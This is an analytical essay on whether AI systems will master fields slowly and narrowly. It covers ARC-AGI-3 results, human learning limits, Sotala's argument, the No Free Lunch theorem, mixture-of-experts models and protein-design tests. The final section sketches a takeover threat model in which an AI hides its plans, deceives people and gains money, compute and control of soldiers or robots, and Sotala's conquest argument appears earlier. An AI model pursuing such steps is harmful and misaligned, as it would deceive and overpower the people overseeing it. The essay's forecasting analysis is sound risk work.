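The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model with this kind of memory completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. People keep their memories between moves, so the adapted setup's higher score is arguably the fairer comparison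 with them.

Even a score of 100 percent does not make the model superhuman. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, but the median tester is not a top player. The games also vary in how hard people find them. ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by humans, which means that at least two of about ten testers finished it.

Targeted preparation could explain some of the improvement. Developers can't train on the test games because they are unpublished, but they could create thousands of similar games and train on those. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the earlier puzzles' numerical colour code in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention it. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, Astra's success would be closer to near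 transfer, like a Samsung owner learning to use an iPhone.

There is good evidence that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without being good at much else. The program in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) learned nothing and only kept a map of where each action led. It completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels in an early version of the benchmark, far more than the language models of the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a system from Tufa Labs scored 72.56 percent in the foundation's 2026 contest. The winning systems can run without an internet connection, so they do not rely on a company's largest models.

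Preparation can also be too specific to help with other games. The foundation asked researchers to build software around a language model for three of the games. With this software, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but still scored 0 on another. Astra's success across the unpublished games requires something broader, because the foundation deliberately made them different from the published ones.

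Marcus (2026), a sceptic, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he was impressed that the model wrote itself compact rules for how each game worked. But he wants to know how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. His worry is reasonable, because a player of these games sees the result of each move at once, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked. Still, the result weakens the pace claim, that machines will master fields one by one and therefore slowly. At least in small games with quick feedback, a model can now learn an unfamiliar task in fewer moves than most people.

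### An AI that writes superhuman GPU code

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a thought experiment about an AI system that is far better than any human programmer at writing fast code for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. He describes two extremes for how deeply that skill could connect with the system's other abilities.

At one extreme, the skill is like a separate tool attached to the system. It makes little use of the system's other knowledge, and developers could move it into a small, weak model. People could then use that model almost as well as the original system uses the skill.

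At the other extreme, the system writes good GPU code by combining specialist knowledge with general intelligence and clever methods. With a little practice, it could use those methods in a very different field. Developers could not move the skill into a weak model, because a model without the general abilities would write worse code.

In 2025 Greenblatt thought the leading models were much closer to the first extreme for most of their skills, especially those they had practised most. He expected them to move towards the second as they improved. He also thought future systems could match people overall while remaining somewhat worse at connecting what they had learned, because speed, memory and enormous amounts of practice could make up for it.

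Developers could test part of this by training a small model to imitate the expert system's code. If the small model did just as well, developers would have little reason to expect the expert system's skill with GPUs to help it design drugs. If it did much worse, the skill would seem to depend on more general abilities.

But that would not show that learning to write GPU code had improved those abilities. Maria, the fast learner in the earlier example, used her general quickness to learn chess, but learning chess did not improve her bookkeeping. To test whether the GPU training had helped, developers could take two copies of a model, train only one of them on GPU code, and then teach both an unrelated subject such as contract law. If the copy trained on GPU code needed fewer examples to reach the same standard, that training would have made it a faster learner.

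## Which limits on human experts come from being human?

Many limits on human experts come from the human lifespan and brain. People die, they can think about only a few things at once, and they can't copy what they know into somebody else's head. These limits mostly don't apply to machines, although machines currently need far more examples than people do. Other limits, such as slow experiments and random noise, apply to anything that learns.

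### Time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argues that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from limits on people's time, computation and communication.

Limited time forces people to learn from little data. Hardly anyone lives for a million hours (about 114 years), and a child who needed a million examples to recognise a dog would have little time to learn anything else. People learn quickly by starting with strong expectations about what the world is like.

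People have to break big problems into parts and take shortcuts because they have limited computation. Chunking also helps, because it lets them fit more into a small memory. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that some behaviour that looks irrational is a good use of limited mental resources. For example, a diner might order the second-cheapest wine because comparing all sixty bottles on the list would take more effort than a better choice is worth.

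Communication between people is limited to what they can say, write or demonstrate. A pianist can describe how to play a trill, but her pupil still has to practise it. Griffiths traces teaching and the gradual build-up of human culture to this limit.

These limits explain much of the specialisation on which the argument from human expertise is based. A surgeon takes years to learn to operate, can't copy the skill into a colleague, and eventually retires, so a hospital needs many people who have each learned one job. A machine's developers can speed up its practice, buy it more chips and copy the trained system. They still have to pay for the chips, and a robot that runs on a battery faces limits closer to a person's than a model in a data centre does.

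### A master's practice and AlphaZero's

In chess, a machine can get much more practice than a human can. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) cites Simon and Chase's estimate that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours on the game. Gobet and Campitelli also surveyed 104 Argentinian players about their practice. In a later analysis of the survey, quoted by the economics website Econlib (2014), the 16 masters averaged 10,530 hours.

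A master who spent all 10,530 hours playing one-hour games would play 10,530 games. AlphaZero played 44 million games during its nine hours of chess training, according to Silver and colleagues, or about 4,200 times as many. A person playing one-hour games without sleep would need about 5,000 years to match that.

Each of DeepMind's 5,000 chips played about 8,800 of these games in nine hours, which is most of the number a master plays in a career, and a single network learned from all of them. Masters also study other people's games, which is faster than playing. But even if they got through ten games an hour, AlphaZero would have trained on about 400 times as many.

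### What a teenager hears and a model reads

Language models have a similar advantage. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an eighteen-year-old who had listened to nonstop speech for sixteen hours a day since birth would have heard about 950 million words, far more than real teenagers have heard.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so that is roughly 225 billion English words, nearly 240 times the teenager's impossible maximum. Developers now use much more. Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some 28,000 times the maximum.

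### Why so much practice is also a weakness

These figures also show that machines have poor sample efficiency. The chess comparison exaggerates this, because AlphaZero ended up far better than any human master. It overtook Stockfish three-sevenths of the way through its training, after about 19 million games if it played at a steady rate. It presumably passed human masters well before that. But even 1 percent of its training was 440,000 games, about 40 times as many as the imaginary master played.

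The comparison with a teenager is even rougher. The teenager has also spent eighteen years looking at things, picking them up and asking questions about them. The model learned some law, medicine and programming, and many languages, so some of the extra text went toward covering more subjects and languages.

How much poor sample efficiency matters depends on how quickly the examples arrive:

learning time = examples needed ÷ examples per hour

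The master needed 10,530 games at one an hour. AlphaZero used 44 million, but it played 4.9 million an hour. A machine can therefore need thousands of times more examples than a person and still learn faster, if it gets them quickly enough.

Surgery would be harder. Suppose a trainee surgeon needs 1,000 operations to become competent, and a machine needs 4,200 times as many. If a thousand hospitals each supplied ten patients a day, the machine would be competent in 14 months. But by then it would have operated on 4.2 million people, and it would have operated badly on the early ones.

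A model can learn much more efficiently once it has finished its main training. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. This fits how people learn new games, which they do quickly because they have already spent years learning other things.

### Copying a skill

Every chess master has to start as a beginner, even if both parents are grandmasters. Copying a trained network takes only as long as copying a file, so anyone can download KataGo and have a superhuman Go player within hours. A country that wants a thousand more anaesthetists has to train a thousand people, whereas it would need to train a machine only once.

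The ability to copy a trained machine weakens the claim that machines will master fields one by one and therefore slowly. Training a machine in anaesthetics might take as long as training a person, but every hospital could then have a copy the next day.

A copy also has all the original's faults. The ring attack that beats one copy of KataGo will work on every other copy of the same version. Patients ask for second opinions because doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion from a copy of the same machine is less useful.

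Adding a skill to a network that already has others is also harder than copying the whole network. Further training can damage the existing skills, as happened to the small Qwen model that was trained on science and then maths.

### Sotala's argument that people are not near the limits

Sotala used research on human experts to estimate how far AI could surpass them. The 2017 paper begins with an objection from the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence and others, who argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be very useful. Small errors grow as a forecast looks further ahead. If the error doubles every d days, then

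days of useful forecast = d × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ error at the start)

If errors double every d days, cutting the starting error to a tenth extends a forecast by only about 3.3 × d days. When errors double every day and a half, that is about five days, which matches the most that such an improvement in measurements might add to weather forecasts.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are close to them. The reasoning goes like this:

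1. Intelligence is largely the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will achieve a goal.
2. Human experts rely on mental representations, which tell them what to notice, what to expect and what to do. They build these through practice and feedback.
3. In a familiar situation, experts recognise what is going on. In an unfamiliar one, they use their representations to simulate what might happen.
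4. Machine learning systems also build models of regularities in the world, so AI could surpass people through better recognition, better simulation or both.
5. Biology limits how well people do both, and it would be a coincidence if those biological limits fell exactly where more intelligence stops helping.

Sotala cites Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because their working memory can't hold more. For example, one professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict what would happen when Poland moved from socialism to a market economy. The prediction was fairly accurate, but the professor did not foresee that the government would close unproductive factories more slowly than it had promised. A machine could add the government's caution as a fourth factor, and computer models can already handle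 thousands of factors.

An AI system could also investigate several questions at once. The superforecaster Bill Flack had to predict whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first researched whether polonium would still be detectable after several years, then who might have put it there. An AI system could research every possibility at the same time and combine the answers.

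Sotala thinks that modest improvements in simulation might produce large gains. In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, although they probably hadn't considered vastly more factors. But if a few well-chosen factors are enough, a machine's ability to consider thousands may not be much of an advantage. A model with thousands of factors also needs a lot of data to estimate how they affect each other.

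On recognition, Sotala points out that some people learn much more than others from the same experience. The constraints on human brains include the width of the birth canal, the energy that brain cells use and the speed at which they send signals. These constraints are unrelated to how useful faster learning would be.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard objected that a machine would have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that learners can also get feedback from records. Chess students cover the next move in a grandmaster's game, guess it, and then check their guess. A machine could do the same with recorded conversations, and could learn mathematics and software security with little outside contact. Physics would probably require new experiments.

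Sotala concludes that no AI could completely plan a conquest of the world in advance, but that AI might still adapt to events faster than its human opponents. A chess expert doesn't plan the whole game before the first move either. In an early draft, Sotala considered it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within "mere days or weeks". In the reviewed version, Sotala says only that a fairly rapid rise can't be ruled out.

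The coincidence argument is persuasive about intelligence in general. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* supports it with a comparison to animals. Racing cars are faster than cheetahs even though natural selection favoured speed in cheetahs, whereas nothing in human evolution favoured skill at scientific research. But the argument can't show that machines could do much better than people at a particular task. Marion Tinsley played checkers almost perfectly, so even a player without human biological limits, such as the birth canal's limit on brain size, could have played only slightly better.

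### How Sotala's premises have fared

Since 2017, AI developers have in effect tested several of Sotala's premises. The premise that a machine could learn from records has held up best. In pretraining, a language model predicts the next word in a text and is then corrected against the actual word, much as the chess student guesses the next move and then checks it. In written conversations, systems that began this way now persuade people more effectively than champion debaters do. Developers also trained these systems on people's judgements of their answers, so records were not their only source of feedback.

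Sotala also suggested that combining learned intuition with programs that check proofs might eventually produce superhuman mathematicians. Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that look like a good guess.

The premise about working memory has less support so far. A language model can process hundreds of pages at once, but the best AI forecasters have only tied with the best people. Perhaps memory was never the main obstacle, or perhaps the models make poor use of all that text. Forecasting may also leave little room to improve on the best people.

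Sotala's suggestion that AI might learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data" has held up worst, at least for training from scratch. Models became more capable while developers trained them on more text, so their success is little evidence of whether they could have done as well with less.

### Learning to drive

A machine with none of the human limits would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by AI Futures Project, illustrate this by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero. In both cases, a better system collects better data, which then improves the system. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars. Developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last, because mistakes could kill people.

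Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to experiment on people to learn something that no one yet knows, as in drug testing and economic policy. They doubt that society will let AI rapidly scale up such experiments, and they don't think it should.

The AI Futures Project blames the delay in self-driving cars on poor sample efficiency, noting that teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It expects sample efficiency to improve and sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. It says that people themselves differ by "orders of magnitude". In Gobet and Campitelli's survey, the slowest player to become a chess master needed eight times as much practice as the fastest. That is less than one order of magnitude, but it leaves out everyone who practised and never became a master.

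In the formula for learning time, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how quickly examples arrive, while the AI Futures Project focuses on how many a machine needs. Both matter, but developers can more easily change the number of examples needed. For example, a self-driving car could in principle learn to handle roundabouts without driving millions of miles.

However, learning to drive safely is different from proving that a car is safe. In the United States, road deaths occur at a rate of slightly more than one per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car caused exactly one death per 100 million miles, then

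chance of no deaths in N miles = e^(−N ÷ 100 million)

Cars that average one death per 100 million miles have a 37 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and a 5 percent chance of driving 300 million. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to be fairly confident, from deaths alone, that its cars were safer than that average. Minor crashes are more common and would provide earlier evidence. A car that learned to drive in twenty hours would need as much testing as one that took twenty years.

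This supports a limited version of the pace claim. Machines may be slow to take over dangerous work even if they learn it quickly, because people will reasonably want evidence first.

### Noise and late feedback

Random variation creates a similar problem in medicine. Suppose that researchers want to compare a new drug with an old one, and that about half of patients recover. By the usual statistical standards, the number of patients they need in each group is roughly

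patients = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ (difference in recovery rates)²

where p is the average recovery rate. If the new drug raises recovery by ten percentage points, 400 patients in each group will usually be enough to detect the benefit. If it raises recovery by two points, the researchers need about 10,000. A superhuman statistician would still need roughly the same number for the same trial.

A better scientist could still save a lot of time by choosing more promising drugs to test, or by finding a blood test that showed sooner whether they were working. The essay on human weaknesses considers the possibility that a planet-sized AI in 2900 will still have to proceed one laboratory trial at a time, but it finds no evidence that people are already as good as possible at choosing which trials to run.

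Some feedback also takes years to arrive. Sotala cites evidence that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. A machine might do better, but its developers would have to wait years to find out, even if it made a million forecasts at once. The machine could practise on past events instead, if its developers could keep it from learning the outcomes beforehand.

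The table lists the main limits and how far each one applies to machines.

| Limit | Human cause | Does it bind machines? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of practice | Short lives and one brain each | Very little, if examples are quick to produce | AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours |
| Working memory | The brain can hold only a few things in mind | Much less | Models can keep hundreds of pages in view, but have only tied with superforecasters |
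| Passing on skills | People have to teach because they can't copy a brain | No, for copies of a whole system | Anyone can download KataGo, including its weaknesses |
| Examples needed to learn | People do relatively well here | Yes, more than people when training from scratch | Even 1 percent of AlphaZero's games was 40 times a master's |
| Slow or dangerous experiments | None | Yes, except where a simulation is good enough | Self-driving cars took more than two decades |
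| Scarce or late feedback | Partly human, since each person sees few results | Yes, though machines can learn from many people's records | Language models learned from text, but a five-year forecast still takes five years to check |
| Noise | None | Yes | Detecting a two-point improvement in recovery takes about 10,000 patients per group |

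## Must one system that does everything lose to specialists?

A system that does many jobs will often do each one worse than an equally large system built for that job alone. It doesn't have to be worse, because jobs overlap and the general system may be far larger. A machine that loses to specialist machines can still beat people. By the Elo formula, a chess program rated halfway between Stockfish and Magnus Carlsen would lose a 100-game match to Stockfish by about 88 points to 12 and beat Carlsen by the same score.

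The breadth claim is that no single system will be superhuman, meaning better than the best people, in nearly every field. An argument that specialist systems always beat general ones supports this claim only if general systems also fall short of the best people.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argued for specialists in February 2026. They begin with people, whom natural selection shaped for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive. People find walking easy and chess hard, but engineers have found it much easier to build a chess program than a robot that walks well. Goldfeder and colleagues even argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because humans are bad at it.

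A system that spends energy or memory on one task has less for the others. Biologists see a similar trade-off in species that live in several environments. These species have useful traits for each environment but never the ideal combination for any one. Markets may add to the pressure to specialize, because customers will drop a model that is too expensive or too inaccurate at the job they need done. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore think it very unlikely that an AI system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will beat a specialist at either task.

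They want developers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new.

If developers reached this goal, the pace claim would be false and the breadth claim would matter much less. Suppose such a system needed one day to learn a new job. An employer could have a hundred copies each learn a different job, and a day later the copies would together outperform people at all hundred, even though no single copy would be general.

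### Hassabis's reply

LeCun had put the argument more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only think they are general, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

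Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described the brain as roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure any other computer can. He accepted that a real system has to specialise to some degree because its resources are finite.

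Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither standard helps much in judging what one AI system could do. Hassabis's is too easy to meet. A home computer from 1982 could run GPT-6 with unlimited memory and time, but that doesn't make it intelligent. The standard in the reply is too hard, because most possible problems are not worth solving. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts must cover about a billion combinations. Nearly all such rules can't be described in a way much shorter than listing the billion answers, and no person could learn one or has any reason to.

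Hassabis had a better argument. He found it amazing that people invented chess and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Those brains did not evolve to design airliners, so some of the abilities that did evolve must be useful far beyond their original purpose. But people may still design airliners badly compared with what is possible, just as they play chess badly compared with Stockfish.

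### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a piece of mathematics, the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It applies to methods that search for a good option by trying one, seeing its score and then choosing another, without trying any option twice. The options and the possible scores are both finite in number. A problem is a function f that gives every option a score. For any two methods A and B, any number of tries m, and any sequence of scores v₁ to vₘ,

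Σ_f P(v₁, …, vₘ | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(v₁, …, vₘ | f, m, B)

Here P is the chance that a method gets exactly those scores in that order, and the sum runs over every possible function f. So if every possible problem counts equally, both methods get good scores equally often, and neither is better on average.

For example, suppose a prospector has time to dig at two of three sites, and each site either has gold or doesn't. There are eight possible arrangements of gold. The table compares two plans.

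| Where the gold is | Dig at A, then B | Dig at A, then C |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Fails | Fails |
| A only | Finds gold | Finds gold |
| B only | Finds gold | Fails |
| C only | Fails | Finds gold |
| A and B | Finds gold | Finds gold |
| A and C | Finds gold | Finds gold |
| B and C | Finds gold | Finds gold |
| All three | Finds gold | Finds gold |
| Total | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Every other plan also succeeds in six of the eight cases. Waiting to see what is at A before choosing the next site doesn't improve the prospector's chances, because when all eight arrangements are equally likely, the result at A doesn't help predict what is at B or C.

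Now suppose that A and B are in the same valley, so that either both have gold or neither does. Only four arrangements remain: gold nowhere, at C only, at A and B, or at all three. Digging at A and then B finds gold in two of them, while digging at A and then C finds it in three. The second plan is better because it uses a fact about the world.

Real problems are full of such facts. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if one dot changes colour. If every possible way of labelling photographs were equally likely, changing one dot would be as likely as not to change the correct label, and no method could learn to recognise cats. One method can do better than another on almost every problem people care about and do worse only on problems that nobody will ever have.

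The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, since they also tie with every other system when all problems count equally. It also allows one program to contain several methods. A program could check whether the board was for chess or Go, then run Stockfish or KataGo, and it would play each game as well as the specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the theorem rules out a system that is the best at everything, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only requires a system to excel in nearly every domain of interest.

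### How much specialists gain from a fixed capacity

The argument about finite resources is more practical. As Goldfeder and colleagues put it, a system that divides its energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But people care about a finite number of tasks, and many of them have something in common.

Suppose that a network has to do ten jobs and that each job requires 100 skills. Some of these, such as reading and arithmetic, are the same for all ten jobs. If the shared fraction is s and the network has room for C skills, it can learn the shared ones first and divide the remaining room equally among the jobs. For each job,

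skills learned = 100s + (C − 100s) ÷ 10

up to a maximum of 100. The table gives the result for different amounts of room and overlap.

| Room in the network | No overlap | Half shared | 90% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 skills | 10 | 55 | 91 |
| 200 skills | 20 | 65 | 100 |
| 500 skills | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| 1,000 skills | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A specialist needs room for only 100 skills to do its job perfectly. A general network of the same size does very badly if its jobs have no skills in common, but nearly as well as the specialist if they share 90 percent of their skills. A general network with room for 1,000 skills matches the specialist at every level of overlap in the table.

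These numbers don't account for negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other, but warn that others compete for the same capacity.

The example also assumes a limit to how much anyone can learn about a job. Without one, a specialist of equal size may always stay ahead. Suppose that a tenfold increase in capacity halves the number of mistakes. A general network that does ten unrelated jobs has a tenth of its capacity for each, so it makes twice as many mistakes as a specialist of the same size. If the general network makes mistakes 8 percent of the time and the specialist 4 percent, giving both a thousand times more capacity would lower those rates to 1 percent and 0.5 percent. If the best person makes mistakes 3 percent of the time, the larger general network would be better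 than any person but still worse than the specialist.

In practice, general and specialist models are seldom the same size, because a company can spend more on a model it sells to everyone than on one that only protein chemists will buy.

### Specialists inside one model

Developers can also build specialisation into a general model. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses between them. For each token, such a layer works like this:

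1. The router gives every expert a score.
2. It selects the experts with the highest scores, often one or two of them.
3. Those experts process the token while the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds up their results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

As a formula,

output = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's current representation, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i produces, and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for any expert that the router did not select.

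This reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Suppose a model has 64 experts of 10 billion adjustable numbers each, plus 20 billion that it uses for every token. The model stores 660 billion numbers, but if the router picks two experts per token, it uses only 40 billion for each. Its developers can add experts to make room for more skills without much increase in the computation per token.

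The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to law and another to medicine. The router and the experts are trained together, and the resulting division of labour may make little sense to a person. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious pattern in the router's choice of experts for different subjects.

Goldfeder and colleagues see these models as an admission that specialisation works. They also concede that a general system might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing. A hospital has specialised departments and can still treat many diseases. If a single system may likewise contain as many specialised parts as it needs, the argument for specialists is advice about how to build such a system and hardly supports the breadth claim.

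### A test on proteins

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold's developers designed and trained it to predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that as computers grow more powerful, developers will need to know less about proteins to build such a system, but they think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

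In November 2026 a general model did surprisingly well at related tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. One task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. The company Onava made 322 of GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 showed signs of binding, including at least one for each of the five targets.

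GPT-6.2 had help, though. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) explains, it designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In another experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the sequences of the loops that six small antibodies use to grip their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound to it. This was an easier problem because the original antibodies already worked.

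The table compares OpenAI's models with specialists, using figures from 凤凰网 and from oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bind in the laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
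| Working out how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

Only the first row comes from laboratory tests, and its results are not directly comparable. The 19 percent comes from RFdiffusion's original paper, where the targets were not exactly the same, and success depends heavily on the target. Of GPT-6.2's 35 successes, 18 were against one target and only one was against another. In the second row, the 43.7 percent belongs to an unreleased OpenAI model, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models might have memorised some of the benchmark answers.

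According to oaoage, OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. AlphaFold was built for this task, so the specialist is still better at the example Goldfeder and colleagues chose. On related tasks, the general models ranged from somewhat worse than the specialists to much better. But some of those specialists were old. RFdiffusion came out in 2023, and a new specialist with GPT-6's budget might be far better than both RFdiffusion and GPT-6.

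A general model can also use specialists as tools. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked Claude to design proteins to bind to particular targets. Claude decided which specialised design programs to install and ran them itself. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of its 1,320 designs bound, with successes against 14 of 15 targets. Claude relied on the programs for much of the skill, as a family doctor relies on a laboratory for blood tests. But a system that can pick the right specialist and use it well has less need to match that specialist's skill, provided somebody has already built the specialist.

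Some specialists are themselves general models with extra training. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes a life-science model that combines the coding and tool use of the general model GPT-5.5 with greater skill in subjects such as medicinal chemistry. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a life-science benchmark. So specialising helped, but the model also needed general skills.

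### Could a collection of specialists be general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human skill is narrow, so people are not general and AI needn't be either. Kilov has much the same view of people but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In March 2026 he argued that if narrow skills are enough to make people intelligent, a large enough collection of narrow AI skills is general intelligence. He calls such a collection an "archipelago of experts".

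Kilov was answering David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who in 2025 had distinguished emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A capability is skill at a particular task, which may appear as a model grows. One of their examples is adding three-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from 1 percent to 80 percent as language models grew from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters. Intelligence, in their view, means solving many different problems with a few compact ideas, or doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, which applies in several parts of physics. They think language models are more like "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

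Kilov replies that by this standard most human thinking isn't intelligent. His example is a 1998 chess match in which both players could consult a computer. Garry Kasparov drew it 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. Kilov takes this to mean that Kasparov's advantage had come mainly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly, which the computers could now do for both players, though six games are too few to be sure.

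Kilov makes a similar argument about scientific creativity. Some research suggests that each new piece of a scientist's work has about the same chance of being a hit, so scientists who produce more have more hits. A few scientists will then have several great successes partly by luck. Kilov compares them to people who toss a coin 20 times and get at least 15 heads. He says about ten people in 10,000 would do this, but the correct figure is about 207, which strengthens his point.

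Kilov's dispute with Krakauer and colleagues is partly about what to call intelligence. The breadth claim doesn't depend on that, because a collection of modules that together beat the best people at nearly every cognitive task would refute the claim whether or not anyone called the collection intelligent.

It is harder to see how such a collection would handle a problem that no single module covers. Finding a low-cost way to deliver a vaccine to remote villages takes some knowledge of biology, refrigeration and local politics. A thousand fields can form 499,500 different pairs, and nobody is going to build a separate module for each one. Human specialists handle such problems by talking to each other. Modules might share information in a similar way, but they would need good connections between them.

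Krakauer and colleagues also point out that people can learn a new task from spoken instructions in minutes, while other primates need long training by trial and error. A fixed set of calculators could not do that, but GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as it played. Even if much of its skill is a collection of narrow tricks, it can learn new ones, at least in small games.

### Who has the knowledge?

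Lee makes an economic argument for many specialised AIs in his essay for Understanding AI. He argues that computing power is interchangeable but knowledge isn't. A chip can work on poems in the morning and rockets in the afternoon, so whoever has the most chips can use them for anything. But knowing a lot about French literature won't help an AI system design rockets.

Lee expects rocket companies to make the best AI for designing rockets, or at least to help make it, because they know the most about rockets. He compares people who believe one AI will dominate every field to the socialist planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945. Hayek thought central planning would fail because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. Lee thinks much of the knowledge an AI system would need is scattered in the same way.

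He is surely right about French literature, but one system can still know about both novels and rockets, even if knowing about one doesn't help with the other. A library likewise has room for both cookery and engineering books. The small Qwen model that Yang and colleagues trained on maths, science and logic together is a modest example. It nearly matched the maths specialist and beat the science and logic specialists.

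Hayek's point is harder to answer, because a model can't learn from information that is kept private. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. A rival who had read every published book on electricity still wouldn't have known which ones failed. Chip makers and weapons manufacturers keep similar records, and Lee doubts that they will share them with everyone.

The protein results are a weak test of this because protein research is unusually open. AlphaFold's developers trained it on a public archive of protein structures, and anyone can download many of the specialised programs. Even so, the results don't fully fit Lee's prediction. OpenAI is not a drug company, and the designs came from a general model, although OpenAI needed Onava to make and test the proteins.

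Companies can also let a general model read their private files without letting its developer train on them. A rocket maker and a chip maker could then use copies of the same model, each with access only to its own company's secrets. Lee could be right that power will stay widely spread even if a single model does the work for both companies. Chip manufacturing would be a better test than proteins, because so much of the important knowledge is secret. If Lee is right, a general model should do poorly at it until the chip makers share what they know.

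## What should this evidence change in forecasts of AI risk?

The evidence should lower forecasts of catastrophes that require one machine to be far better than people at nearly everything. It should have much less effect on other forecasts. A criminal who wants to rob banks online doesn't need a machine that is superhuman at anything but hacking. A machine that was superhuman only at AI research might even help to build one with general superhuman capability.

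How much a forecast should change therefore depends on how its author expects the catastrophe to happen.

### Takeover by one system

To take over the world, an AI system would have to get money and computing power, hide its plans, persuade or deceive people, and eventually control soldiers or robots. That is a long list, but much shorter than a list of nearly all cognitive tasks.

If the breadth claim is true, the system will have gaps in its abilities and will depend on people or other machines to fill them. This makes a takeover less likely but doesn't rule it out. Human dictators hold power without being able to repair power stations, and a system that was bad at designing proteins could run a specialist program, as Claude did.

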